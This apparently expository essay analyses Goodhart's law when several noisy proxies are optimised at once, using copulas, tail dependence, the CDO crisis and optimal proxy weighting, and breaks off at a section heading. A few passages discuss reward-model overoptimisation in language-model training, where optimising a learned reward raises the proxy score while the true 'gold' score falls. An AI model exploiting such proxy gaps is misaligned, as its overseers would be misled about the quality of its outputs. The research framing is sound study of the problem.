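# Optimising several imperfect measures at once: correlated errors, joint extremes and Goodhart's law

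## Proxies, errors and what optimisation does to them

Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart had made the original remark in 1975 about monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. School tests, citation counts and the scores used to train AI systems all raise this problem, because in each case somebody wants something they cannot observe directly and optimises a proxy instead.

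Most of the theory deals with a single proxy, but people who make real decisions usually have several. An employer choosing among job applicants might have an interview rating, references and a test score. Each loosely tracks how well the person would do the job, and their errors can have a common source. A charming applicant gets a better interview rating than her work will justify, and better references too, because former bosses also like charming people. Her charm doesn't affect her test score. An employer who hires whoever scores highest on all three may get better workers, or may mostly get more charming ones.

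### Goal, proxy and error

The notation here follows El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a mathematical treatment of the one-measure case. Write G for the goal, M for the proxy and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the error, which is whatever separates the two:

M = G + ξ

With k proxies there is still one goal, but there are k errors:

M1 = G + ξ1, M2 = G + ξ2, …, Mk = G + ξk

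For the employer, charm is the shared error in ξ1 (interview) and ξ2 (references), which also contain private noise, such as a bad night's sleep or a referee in a hurry. The test's error, ξ3, contains only private noise. The equations assume that all the scores are on the same scale as the goal, so a test marked out of 100 needs rescaling first. The sign of ξ varies between papers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same three letters but writes G = M + ξ, which makes an overestimate a negative error.

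The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. Correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. If the error is independent of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal depends only on how the two variances compare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write ε² for the error's variance divided by the goal's, and then

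ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²)

A proxy can contain a lot of error even when its correlation with the goal sounds respectable. At ρ = 0.9, the error's variance is about a quarter of the goal's. At ρ = 0.5 it is three times the goal's, and at ρ = 0.3 about ten times.

Variance describes the typical size of an error, but optimisation selects for unusually large errors, so it also matters how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail. A variable X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. This means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A variable without this property is light-tailed.

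The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, where P(ξ > t) ≈ t^(−α), are heavy-tailed, and the exponent α is the tail index. With a tail index of 3, an error above 10 units is 8 times rarer than an error above 5. For a normal error with a standard deviation of one unit, it is about 4 × 10^16 times rarer. When the sum of two independent normal quantities is very large, both are usually fairly large, but when the quantities are heavy-tailed, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary. If the enormous one is the error, a top score is almost no evidence about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and Kwa and colleagues, have theorems to that effect.

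### Three models of optimisation

"Optimising a proxy" can mean several things, and results proved for one meaning do not automatically carry over to another.

In the simplest model, the employer keeps everyone who scores above a threshold, and the share kept, such as the top 10% or the top 1%, measures the selection pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens as this share shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues also study a version of this model and say it could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

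In best-of-n selection, the employer sees n applicants and hires the one with the highest score, so n measures the optimisation pressure. AI developers do the same with language models. The model writes n answers, and the developers keep the one scored highest by a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict what human judges would prefer.

The third model is less familiar outside machine learning. Suppose the employer used to hire by lottery and now wants to favour high scorers without straying too far from the lottery's odds. She maximises the expected score minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the new odds and the old, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old, averaged over outcomes drawn from the new policy. It is zero if nothing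 has changed, and large if the new policy often produces outcomes that were very rare under the old one. A weight, β, sets how much the penalty counts, and lowering β raises the selection pressure. Developers commonly train language models this way. The old policy is the model before this stage of training, the score comes from the reward model, and the penalty is meant to keep the new model to outputs that the reward model still scores roughly correctly.

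Best-of-n has a KL divergence too, and it is small: log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this formula and reports experiments comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's behaviour step by step to earn more reward. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to get the same improvement. KL can therefore measure optimisation pressure within one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods.

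### One proxy with normal error

Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are normal and independent, G has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.5. The error then has variance 3, and the proxy has variance 4 and standard deviation 2.

Suppose we select the top 1% by proxy. The top 1% of any normal distribution average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so this group averages 2.67 on the proxy and half that, 1.33, on the goal. In the raw units of M = G + ξ, the group's average score is 5.33, of which 1.33 is goal and 4.00 is error.

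Gao and colleagues prove in an appendix that, in general, the expected goal at a given proxy score equals the score (measured from its mean) times Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). Here that fraction is a quarter, so each extra point of score brings, on average, a quarter of a point of quality and three quarters of a point of error.

How bad that is depends on what the employer expected. The new hires beat the average applicant by 1.33 standard deviations on average, which is a large gain from a measure that is three parts noise to one part signal. But selecting with a perfect measure would have produced a gain of 2.67, and an employer who takes the scores at face value expects 5.33. About one in fifteen of the new hires will be worse than the average applicant.

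| Share kept | Average proxy (standard deviations) | Average goal (standard deviations) | Correlation of proxy and goal within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.98 | 0.13 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, and people who disagree about whether Goodhart's law applies here are sometimes looking at different columns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation. They prove that in the normal case it tends to zero as the share kept shrinks, but extremely slowly, and they call this a very weak Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* instead defines the absence of any Goodhart effect by two conditions, that the correlation stays positive beyond some threshold and that the average goal climbs to its maximum. The normal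 case meets both. The employer cares about the average goal, because she wants good hires and has little use for an accurate ranking among the people she has already chosen. By that standard more pressure always helps, though each further step helps less.

The other two models of optimisation give the same split. The best of 100 applicants by proxy is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.25 on the goal. Increasing the pool a hundredfold, to 10,000 applicants, raises the second figure only to 1.93. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows more generally that, for large n, the expected gain on the proxy grows like √(2 ln n), and a share ρ² of that gain is genuine, which is a quarter when ρ is 0.5. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy raises the average proxy by Var(M)/β and the average goal by Var(G)/β, so the share is again a quarter. This agreement between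 the models depends on the normal distribution, and there is no reason to expect it for other errors.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The arithmetic above describes one of four kinds of failure that Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) turned the list into simple models. Later papers tend to cite this classification, though there are others, such as Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which sorts the causes differently.

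Regressional Goodhart is the normal case just worked through. Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the result on the goal is lower than the proxy score suggests. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps, but the best player he could name was 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not identical. The applicant with the top score is still the best choice. An employer who knows the variances can get an accurate expectation by shrinking every score to a quarter of its size, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

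Extremal Goodhart is worse because the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, so what one learned from ordinary cases misleads. Suppose height is used as a proxy for basketball ability. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A regression fitted to ordinary people would not have predicted how well he could play, however much one shrank its estimates towards the mean.

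Manheim and Garrabrant split this kind in two. In what they call model insufficiency, the relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is close enough in the range they have seen. An employer might fit a straight line to the test scores and later performance of past hires, nearly all of whom had middling scores, when the true curve flattens out above that range. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, most people who score above a certain mark might have seen the test beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant's own examples are an instrument that may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, and the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

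*Goodhart Taxonomy* also has an abstract example, which shows that extremal failure needs no strange mechanism. A proxy and a goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, except that points outside a large circle around the centre are ruled out. Suppose we draw many points and keep the one with the highest proxy. At first, drawing more points tends to raise both the proxy and the goal of the selected point. With enough draws, however, the selected point is at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

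With the circle at 6 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the expected goal rises to about 2.3 when the proxy is near 4.8, then falls to 0.8 at 5.9 and zero at 6. A proxy value of 4.8 or more turns up about once in 1.3 million draws, so no employer will meet this problem in this form, but a computer search over a very large space might. Without the circle, the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy. Garrabrant points out that extremal Goodhart disappears in a plain multivariate normal distribution but regressional Goodhart remains.

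That difference gives a rough test. If independent normal noise is the only problem, the goal must keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues checked this by using a large "gold" reward model as the true goal, training smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimising against the smaller ones. The gold score rose and then fell. They think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible, because optimisation carries the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. But they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution from the one they assumed could also produce the fall, and heavy-tailed noise is an obvious candidate.

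*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares regressional and extremal failure to interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failure is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. That seems right as far as one can check it from ordinary data. An employer can estimate her regressional shortfall from past hires, but she does not yet have the data that would reveal an extremal problem.

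The remaining two kinds require somebody to act on the system, whereas the first two need only selection. In causal Goodhart, the person optimising raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like someone who takes up basketball to grow taller. If an employer pays for interview coaching, interview ratings will rise but the quality of work will stay the same. In adversarial Goodhart, other people distort the proxy to serve their own aims. Aspiring basketball players lie about their height, and job applicants who know that references count will choose the referee who praises them most. Most of what follows from M = G + ξ concerns selection, so these two kinds matter here mainly as sources of error.

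### From one proxy to several

"Multidimensional Goodhart" would be a natural name for the employer's problem, but it is not an established term with an agreed definition. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the forum where Garrabrant published his post, points to his four kinds and a long list of further reading, and has no multidimensional kind. The phrase could just as well suggest a different problem. Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses goals that have many features, such as happiness and beauty, and proxies that cover only some of them. Maximising such a proxy drains resources from whatever it leaves out. The employer's goal, by contrast, is a single quantity, and she has several noisy readings of it.

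Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric and deal with this case in a footnote, where they state without argument that "use of multiple metrics and restrictions follows similar dynamics". In one sense this is almost trivially true. Any fixed rule for combining the three scores, such as a plain average, turns them into a single proxy with a single error, and all four kinds of failure can then happen to it. However, the result of optimising that proxy depends heavily on what its error looks like. This is determined by how the separate errors relate to one another, which the one-proxy models do not represent.

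Garrabrant notes that if a second proxy has an error independent of the first, one can optimise on the first and use the second to find out what one got. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back some data for testing. Suppose the employer picks the top 1% on the interview. As before, they average 5.33 on the interview and 1.33 in true quality. Their test scores, which charm does not affect, will also average 1.33, matching their true quality. Now suppose she checks their references, and charm accounts for half the error variance in both the interview and the references. The references will average 3.33, which is 2 points above true quality.

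She could not have seen the problem in the proxies' correlations with the goal, which are all 0.5. She might even have found the correlations among the proxies reassuring. Interview and references correlate at about 0.63, while interview and test correlate at only 0.25, and it is easy to mistake closer agreement for better evidence.

The case for using several measures anyway is reasonable. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a paper on designing metrics for organisations, Manheim (2018) argues that adding metrics can sometimes improve a system even when each is less well correlated with the goal than the first. For example, a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience predicts basketball ability better than height alone. He also expects several metrics to be harder to game, because they typically require different behaviours that pull against each other. But some metrics reward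 the same behaviour. An applicant who can charm an interviewer can also charm a former boss, and so raise both the interview score and the reference. Whether a second or third score protects the employer therefore depends on whether the errors tend to be large in the same applicants, especially the few at the top of the list, from whom she hires.

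## Why correlation says little about joint extremes

Charm accounts for half the error variance in both the interview and the references, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The applicants whose interview error is in the top 1% are the ones the interview overrates most. If the errors are jointly normal, about 13% of these applicants also have a reference error in the top 1%. Under other distributions with much the same overall association, the share is 29% or 42%, and the three shares differ more as the employer becomes more selective.

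### Ranks and copulas

To compare such distributions, one has to separate how large each error tends to be from whether the two errors are large together. Ranks do this. Replace each applicant's interview error with the share of applicants who have a smaller one, so that someone at the 97th percentile gets 0.97, and do the same with the reference errors. Each set of ranks is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like, and the only thing left to study is how the ranks pair up. Statisticians call the joint distribution of the ranks a copula. If U and V are the two ranks, the copula is the function

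C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v)

For independent errors, C(u, v) is u times v. If the two ranks always agree, it is the smaller of u and v.

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution comes apart in this way. Write F1 and F2 for the distribution functions of the individual errors (the marginals) and H for their joint distribution function. Sklar's theorem says that

H(x, y) = C(F1(x), F2(y))

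for some copula C, and that only one C will do if the marginals are continuous. It also works in reverse, since any copula can join any pair of marginals. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, a history of copulas in banking, explain the theorem with the deaths of married couples. If the deaths were independent, an insurer could multiply the husband's probability of dying by a given age by the wife's. But the death of one spouse can raise the other's chances of dying, and a copula adds that dependence without changing either person's own life expectancy. When three actuarial researchers, Frees, Carriere and Valdez, did the calculation, the value of an annuity covering both spouses fell by about 5%.

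The theorem means that the employer cannot tell from how heavy each error's tails are whether the errors will be extreme together. Two heavy-tailed errors can be independent, and two normally distributed errors can have a copula that makes them peak in the same applicants.

Correlation depends on both the marginals and the copula. If two standard normal errors have a correlation of 0.5, exponentiating both lowers the correlation to 0.38 but leaves the copula unchanged, because nobody's rank changes. More generally, as *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* explains, a change in the marginals usually changes the correlation and leaves the copula unchanged. Kendall's tau is a fairer way to match copulas because it uses only ranks. It is the probability that both errors put two randomly chosen applicants in the same order, minus the probability that they don't. For jointly normal errors with a correlation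 of 0.5, tau is exactly one third, so the two errors give the same order two times in three.

### Three copulas with the same tau

The usual measure of joint extremes is the coefficient of upper tail dependence,

λ = lim P(V > u | U > u) as u → 1

The tail-dependence coefficient λ is the limit, as u approaches 1, of the probability that one error is above its u-quantile given that the other is above its own. *A new estimator for the tail-dependence coefficient* (Ferreira, 2011) traces the idea to a 1960 paper by Sibuya. Because the definition uses only ranks, λ depends on the copula and not on the marginals.

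The normal copula is the copula of jointly normal variables. Its λ is zero for every correlation below 1. For example, if the correlation is 0.5, an applicant whose interview error is 4 standard deviations above the mean has an expected reference error of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around that. For her reference error to reach 4 as well, it must exceed its expected value by 2.3 of these smaller standard deviations. For both errors to reach 8, the reference error must exceed its expected value by 4.6 of them. The more extreme the first error is, the less likely the second is to be as large.

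The Student t copula comes from a small change to the normal model. Draw a jointly normal pair, then multiply both numbers by the same random factor, which is usually moderate and occasionally very large. Most extreme values now occur because the factor was large, and in that case it has inflated both numbers. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, with smaller values meaning more often. The formula is

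λ = 2 · t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4, λ is about 0.08 at ρ = 0, 0.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.63 at ρ = 0.9. As ν grows, the copula approaches the normal one and λ goes to zero.

When ρ = 0, the two errors are uncorrelated, yet an applicant in the top 0.1% on one has about an 8% chance of being in the top 0.1% on the other. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.1%. Something like this could happen to the employer if some applicants are hard to judge, for instance because they come from a profession she doesn't know. Their interviews and references would both be less reliable than usual, but they would not tend to be wrong in the same direction.

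The Gumbel copula has a parameter θ of at least 1 and the formula

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

Setting v equal to u gives C(u, u) = u^(2^(1/θ)), and a line of calculus then gives λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ). Kendall's tau is 1 − 1/θ, so θ = 1.5 gives the same tau as the other two copulas, and λ is then 0.41. Unlike the t copula, the Gumbel copula is asymmetric, because very large values still tend to occur together in the limit while very small ones do not. A few accomplished self-promoters among ordinary applicants might produce errors with roughly this pattern.

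The table gives the probability that one error is in the stated top share, given that the other is. The last three rows all have a tau of one third.

| Copula of the two errors | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | Limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Normal, ρ = 0.5 | 13% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 29% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 42% | 41% | 41% | 41% |

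In a pool of a million applicants, 1,000 have an interview error in the top 0.1%. If the errors were independent, one of those 1,000 would also have a reference error in the top 0.1%. The number rises to 54 with the normal copula, about 260 with the t copula and about 410 with the Gumbel copula.

*Exact regions for the symmetrized Blest coefficient* (2026) extends the point beyond these three textbook families for one measure of association, a rank correlation that gives more weight to one end of the ranking. Any value of this coefficient strictly between −1 and 1 can occur with any λ from 0 to 1. The proof changes the copula inside a tiny square at the corner to fix λ, then uses everything outside the square to set the coefficient. Two errors could therefore be strongly opposed among nearly all applicants and still reach their extremes together. I don't expect to meet such errors in practice,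 but a correlation cannot rule them out, because almost all of it comes from ordinary cases.

### Dependence that fades slowly

Extreme errors can be dependent even when λ is zero. In the normal row of the table, joint extremes at the 99.9% level are 54 times as common as they would be under independence. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* gives the normal copula as an example, since its λ is zero but the dependence between the two variables does not become negligible as both go to infinity.

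Ledford and Tawn (1996) therefore proposed a second coefficient, η, which measures how fast joint extremes die out. Suppose each error exceeds its threshold once in r cases. In the form that *Max-infinitely divisible models and inference for spatial extremes* (2018) gives, the assumption is that

P(both exceed) = ℓ(r) · r^(−1/η)

where ℓ is a function that changes very slowly, such as a logarithm. Independent errors exceed together once in r² cases, so their η is 1/2. If λ is positive, joint extremes are a fixed fraction of single ones, so η is 1. Values between 1/2 and 1 mean that large errors attract each other, but ever more weakly.

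For the normal copula, η = (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5. The probability that the second error is extreme given that the first is then falls roughly as r^(−1/3). Making the threshold ten times stricter divides this probability by about 2.2, or slightly more when ℓ is included. If the errors were independent, it would fall tenfold. Ledford and Tawn also worked out ℓ for the normal case, and *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) reproduces the full formula. The formula gives a probability of 14% at the 99% level and 5.9% at the 99.9% level, close to the exact values of 13% and 5.4%.

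With a correlation of 0.9, η is 0.95 and the decline is slower still. At the 99.9% level, 44% of the applicants who are extreme on one error are also extreme on the other, a higher share than for the t or Gumbel copula in the table. Ranking pairs of proxies by λ alone would give the wrong order at that level of selection, because λ is zero in this case but positive for those two copulas.

*Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) studies normal pairs whose correlation itself varies at random, as it might if charm mattered much more in some occupations than in others. If the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1, the result is a borderline case in which λ is still zero but η equals 1. The paper calls this near asymptotic dependence.

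### How finance met the problem

Banks faced the problem of joint extremes when they began to sell shares in pools of loans. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, divides the income from such a pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only if a large number of borrowers default. The senior tranche's value therefore depends heavily on how often many borrowers default together.

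In the 1980s Oldrich Vasicek modelled this by assuming that the borrowing firms' asset values were jointly normal. MacKenzie and Spears plot his results for a large pool of loans, each with a 2% chance of default. With a correlation of 0.01, losses cluster tightly around 2%. With a correlation of 0.99, the pool behaves almost like a single loan, usually losing nothing but occasionally losing nearly everything. David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, knew Vasicek's model and the work on married couples. He treated a firm's default like a death and used a copula to link the times at which different firms would default. Other copulas were available, but the normal one was familiar and easy to compute, and it became the standard.

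By then, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had warned risk managers that correlation is a misleadingly simple measure of dependence, in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, a 1999 article in *Risk* magazine. Their longer paper, *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, which began as a 1998 report and came out in 2002, describes correlation as natural for normal risks and, more generally, for elliptical ones. The t distribution is also elliptical, so correlation does not determine λ even within that family.

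After the crash, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) wrote in *Recipe for Disaster* that the formula was instrumental in the losses, and that people had largely ignored warnings about its limitations because it was making them so much money. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, call such criticism entirely unjustified, although they agree that the normal copula was too simple for the job. They say many academics and practitioners knew about the flaws and had exposed them repeatedly. Embrechts was defending his own profession, but this claim has independent support.

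MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, a companion to their history, that the modellers they interviewed before the crisis already distrusted the normal copula. Of their 114 interviews with people in the market, 29 took place before the crisis. One complaint was that no single correlation would reproduce the market prices of all the tranches. The safest tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. One would expect this if investors thought joint disasters were more likely than the normal copula allows, though one interviewee's explanation was that nobody would do the paperwork for a very small return.

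MacKenzie and Spears trace the losses that could sink a bank, such as Citigroup's $34 billion, to CDOs built out of mortgage securities. The banks' derivatives departments, which used the formula most intensively, lost on the order of a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. Rating agencies had assessed the CDOs with simpler normal models, using default rates from years of rising house prices and only modest correlations. Standard & Poor's, for example, assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector. Bankers then ran optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn large AAA tranches.

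On this account, λ = 0 was a real defect but probably not the main one. Vasicek's curves show that a normal copula can produce disastrous joint losses if the correlation is high enough, but the agencies used a low one. The bankers' behaviour is also a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the rating was a proxy for safety and they searched for the pools where it most overstated safety.

### Estimating joint extremes

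The employer could try to measure the joint extremes of her own errors. Suppose she has records of 10,000 past applicants and has somehow learned how good each of them really was. Only ten have an interview error above the 99.9% level. The normal copula predicts that about 0.5 of these ten will also have a reference error above that level, and the t copula predicts 2.6. If she finds exactly one, the result favours the normal copula by only two to one, because its probability is about 33% under the normal copula and 17% under the t copula.

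At the 99% level she has a hundred applicants, and it is much easier to tell 13 from 29. But this only tells her about the 99% level. To say anything about the limit, she must assume that the pattern continues, and her choice of method can build in that assumption without her noticing. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* explains that a positive λ requires the copula to have a kink at its corner. Methods that fit a smooth copula remove the kink, so they give a λ of zero whatever the data. Models from extreme value theory can make the opposite error. *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* shows that when a model that assumes lasting dependence is fitted to normally distributed data, it extends the association at ordinary thresholds to all higher ones.

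Statisticians now have better ways to estimate λ and η. Ferreira proved that her estimator of λ converges to the true value as the sample grows. Ledford and Tawn's method for η converts each error into a rarity, so that an error exceeded once in 500 cases becomes 500, and keeps the smaller of each applicant's two rarities. The tail index of these numbers is 1/η. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) applies estimators of η to share returns and finds signs of a positive λ for the banks JP Morgan and Citibank. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (2026) uses a Bayesian method to give the probability that the dependence lasts and the probability that it fades. This seems the most honest way to report the answer when it rests on ten data points.

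Even so, an estimate is most trustworthy within the range of the data, and optimisation may leave that range. If the employer uses her 10,000 records to design a scoring rule and then picks the best of a million new applicants, the winner may well have errors larger than any in the records. An insurer worried about floods also has little data on extremes, but unlike the employer, it does not select for them.

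### Errors with each other, and errors with the goal

The statistical results above hold for any pair of continuous variables and come from work that is not about proxies. To apply them to Goodhart's law, we have to specify the pair, and there are two candidates.

The errors ξ1 and ξ2 are one pair whose joint extremes matter. If both tend to be extreme in the same applicants, averaging the scores, or taking their median or minimum, gives less protection than you would expect from the number of proxies.

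The other pair is an error ξ and the goal G. Suppose the applicants who exaggerate most on their CVs are mostly people with little to show. The largest errors then belong mostly to poor workers, even though exaggeration and quality may be unrelated among ordinary applicants. The relevant quantity in this case is the probability that G is very low given that ξ is very high, which concerns a different corner of the copula from the one λ describes. If interviewers instead overrate exceptional people the most, the largest errors belong to excellent workers, and the employer is still right to hire them.

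Dependence between two errors doesn't imply that either depends on quality, or vice versa. In the running example, charm links the interview error to the reference error but has nothing to do with quality. The error in an exaggerated CV can depend on quality while the error in a test score is pure noise, so the two errors are independent.

The employer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the highest ones reflect quality or charm. If quality has a power-law tail and the errors are normal, interview and reference scores have a λ of 1, because both track quality at the extremes. λ is also 1 if charm has the power-law tail and quality is normal, but then both scores track charm. To tell these cases apart, she has to find out how good the applicants were, which she normally learns only for those she hired.

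## The view that combining proxies cancels their errors

An employer who cannot tell quality from charm using two scores can collect more. When errors have separate causes, such as a bad night's sleep or a hurried referee, some raise an applicant's scores and others lower them, so they partly cancel in the average. Quality affects every score, so it remains in the average. This is the main argument for using many weak measures, and it is a very good one if the errors are separate.

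### Averaging independent errors

Suppose the employer averages k proxies, each equal to the goal plus its own error. The result is G plus the average error. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero, so k errors of variance σ² have a sum with variance kσ². Dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k², and therefore

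Var(average error) = kσ²/k² = σ²/k

The correlation between the average and the goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²/k), where ε² is a single error's variance divided by the goal's. A proxy that correlates 0.3 with the goal has an ε² of 10.1. Averaging ten such proxies lowers this ratio to 1.01 and raises the correlation to 0.71.

| Number of proxies (each correlates 0.3) | Correlation of their average with the goal | Share of each extra point of score that is genuine | Average goal of the top 1%, if all is normal |
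|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 23% | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 50% | 1.88 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 75% | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 91% | 2.54 |

A perfect measure would give 2.67 in the last column. The employer would have to keep only about one applicant in two billion to get the 1.88 of ten proxies from a single one.

If the errors of ten such proxies are independent of each other and of the goal, any two of the proxies correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

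The derivation requires only that the errors have zero covariance, which is a weaker condition than independence. Errors with a Student t copula and ρ = 0 meet this condition, even though they often reach their extremes together.

### Positive weights and normal variables

The employer knows that charm inflates two of her three scores, so she cannot assume independent errors. For jointly normal variables, though, there is a reassuring result that requires nothing about how the errors relate to one another. Measure the goal and all the proxies from their means, and suppose every proxy correlates positively with the goal. Let S = w1M1 + … + wkMk be any weighted sum with positive weights. Then

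Cov(G, S) = w1 Cov(G, M1) + … + wk Cov(G, Mk)

and this is positive because every term is. Now write b for Cov(G, S)/Var(S) and split the goal into two parts, bS and the remainder G − bS. The covariance of the remainder with S is Cov(G, S) − b Var(S), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever S happens to be. Among the applicants with S above a threshold s, this leaves

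E[G | S > s] = Cov(G, S)/Var(S) · E[S | S > s]

The last factor is positive, since S averages zero over everyone, and it grows as the threshold rises. The selected group is therefore better than average, and it improves as the employer becomes more selective. The gain also can't be negative with best-of-n selection, where the expected highest S replaces the last factor, or with a KL penalty of weight β, where the average goal rises by Cov(G, S)/β.

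The covariances among the errors affect the slope only through Var(S), so charm can flatten the slope but cannot reverse it. In the running example, the plain average of interview, references and test has a correlation of 0.65 with quality, compared with 0.50 for one score and 0.71 for the average of three scores with no charm in common. The top 1% by this plain average have a mean quality of 1.74, compared with 1.33 for the top 1% by one score.

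The errors may even depend on the goal, as long as each proxy's overall correlation with the goal stays positive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves this for a single proxy in the limit of extreme selection, under a somewhat stricter condition on the variances.

If optimising several positively correlated proxies gives worse results than not optimising, one of the assumptions must have failed. The employer may have used a negative weight, for instance by marking people down for high test scores because she expects high scorers to get bored. Or the applicants may have responded to her rule by getting coached or choosing kinder referees, so that the covariances she measured no longer hold for the people she is choosing from.

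The remaining possibility is that the scores are not normally distributed at the extremes. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is a fraud, whose true quality is 2 standard deviations below average but who scores 8 points, or 4 standard deviations, above average on all three proxies. Frauds are so rare that they only lower each proxy's correlation with quality from 0.50 to 0.49. But hardly any honest applicant's three scores average 8 points above the mean, so an employer who hires the top one in a thousand will hire almost only frauds. This happens even though all three weights and all three correlations are positive.

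### The best weights

A plain average is rarely the best combination. The weights that give S its highest possible correlation with the goal are

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(M, G)

where Cov(M, G) lists each proxy's covariance with the goal, and Σ is the matrix of the proxies' variances and their covariances with one another. To see why, write c for the list. The squared correlation between S and G is (wᵀc)² divided by Var(G) · wᵀΣw. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps (wᵀc)² at (wᵀΣw)(cᵀΣ⁻¹c), and the cap is reached only when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹c. If all the variables are jointly normal, these weights also give the expected goal for any set of scores, so no non-linear rule does better.

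When the errors are independent of one another and of the goal, the best weight for each proxy is inversely proportional to its error variance. A proxy that correlates 0.5 with the goal then gets 3.4 times the weight of one that correlates 0.3, and the combination correlates 0.55 with the goal. If the employer averaged the two on the goal's scale, the correlation would be 0.48, which is worse than using the better proxy alone. With the best weights, an extra proxy can never lower the correlation, because its weight could always be zero.

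The best weights for the interview, references and test are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 3, because the first two partly overlap. Compared with equal weights, they raise the correlation only from 0.655 to 0.661, so an employer who isn't sure of her covariances loses very little here by weighting the scores equally.

The best weight can also be negative. Suppose the references correlate only 0.3 with quality but 0.8 with the interview, which correlates 0.5 with quality. With both scores in standard deviations, the best rule takes the interview score and subtracts 0.38 times the reference score, because a glowing reference is mostly a sign that charm has inflated the interview. The result correlates 0.53 with quality, compared with 0.42 for a plain average. The negative weight does no harm if the covariances are right, but if the employer estimated them from a few dozen past hires, it may be due to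 chance.

### The selection index in breeding

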